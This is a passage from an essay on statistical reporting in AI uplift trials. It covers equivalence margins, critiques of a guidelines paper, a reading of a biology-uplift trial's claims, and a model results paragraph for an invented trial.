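Vaccaro and colleagues ask for confidence intervals but favour an equivalence test, with margins fixed in advance, after any non-significant result. Because public registration could reveal sensitive details of a task, they suggest that national AI safety institutes host a secure register and that independent reviewers check the methods before data collection begins.

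Their advice is sound, but researchers should also compare significant results with the margin. Otherwise, in the invented trial with 1,000 people per arm, where success rose from 10% to 15%, the researchers would report a significant uplift without mentioning that the data ruled out an uplift of 10 points.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more weight on estimation than on equivalence testing. It recommends reporting the effect in its original units and in standardised form, with a 95% interval and the exact p-value, and using words such as "suggestive" or "strong" in place of "significant". Among the 33 guidelines in its appendix, the only direct recommendation on equivalence testing is a suggestion, under sample size, to "consider equivalence testing" when researchers expect a small effect or none. Other entries address the idea indirectly,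 by recommending that researchers set a threshold for practical significance before the analysis, tie it to the primary outcome, and state in the abstract whether the trial is about superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence.

None of the guidelines tells researchers to compare the interval with the threshold and report the outcome. The graded labels don't replace that comparison, because they describe the evidence against an effect of zero. A p-value of 0.0007 would presumably get one of the stronger labels even if the trial had also shown that the uplift was too small to matter. The guidelines are also new, and according to the paper's limitations section, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

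Hong and colleagues registered no margin for the Active Site trial, but they write that the models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of laboratory procedures and that the benefit was "modest". They also claim to exclude effects above 2.6 times. The most accurate reading is that 2.6 times was the smallest margin they could exclude for a typical task, under one statistical model. Whether 2.6 times is modest depends on the threat model, and Anthropic's lower threshold for its written trial was only slightly higher, at 2.8 times.

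### A model results paragraph

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for stating a result in one sentence. It has places for the population, the type of AI access, the estimate and its interval, the comparison group, the study period and the limits of generalisation. A safety claim needs two more items, the registered margin and the verdict. The paragraph below adds them for an invented trial with 200 people per arm, using Newcombe's method for the difference and Koopman's for the ratio:

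> Before recruitment, the study team registered two margins, an uplift of 10 percentage points and a risk ratio of 2.8. It planned to claim that uplift was below the level of concern only if both 95% intervals ended below their margins. Eighteen of 200 people (9.0%) completed the task with the AI system and the internet, compared with 14 of 200 (7.0%) with the internet alone. The difference was 2.0 points (95% interval −3.5 to 7.5) and the risk ratio was 1.29 (0.67 to 2.49). Both intervals end below their margins, so the trial rules out uplift at the registered level of concern. It does not show that uplift is zero or rule out a doubling of the completion rate. Among the 370 people who attended regularly, the upper limits were 8.0 points and a ratio of 2.5, which lead to the same conclusion. The result applies to adults without laboratory training who worked alone for eight weeks with one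 fixed version of one model, with its safety classifiers switched off. It does not apply to trained biologists, later models or other tasks.
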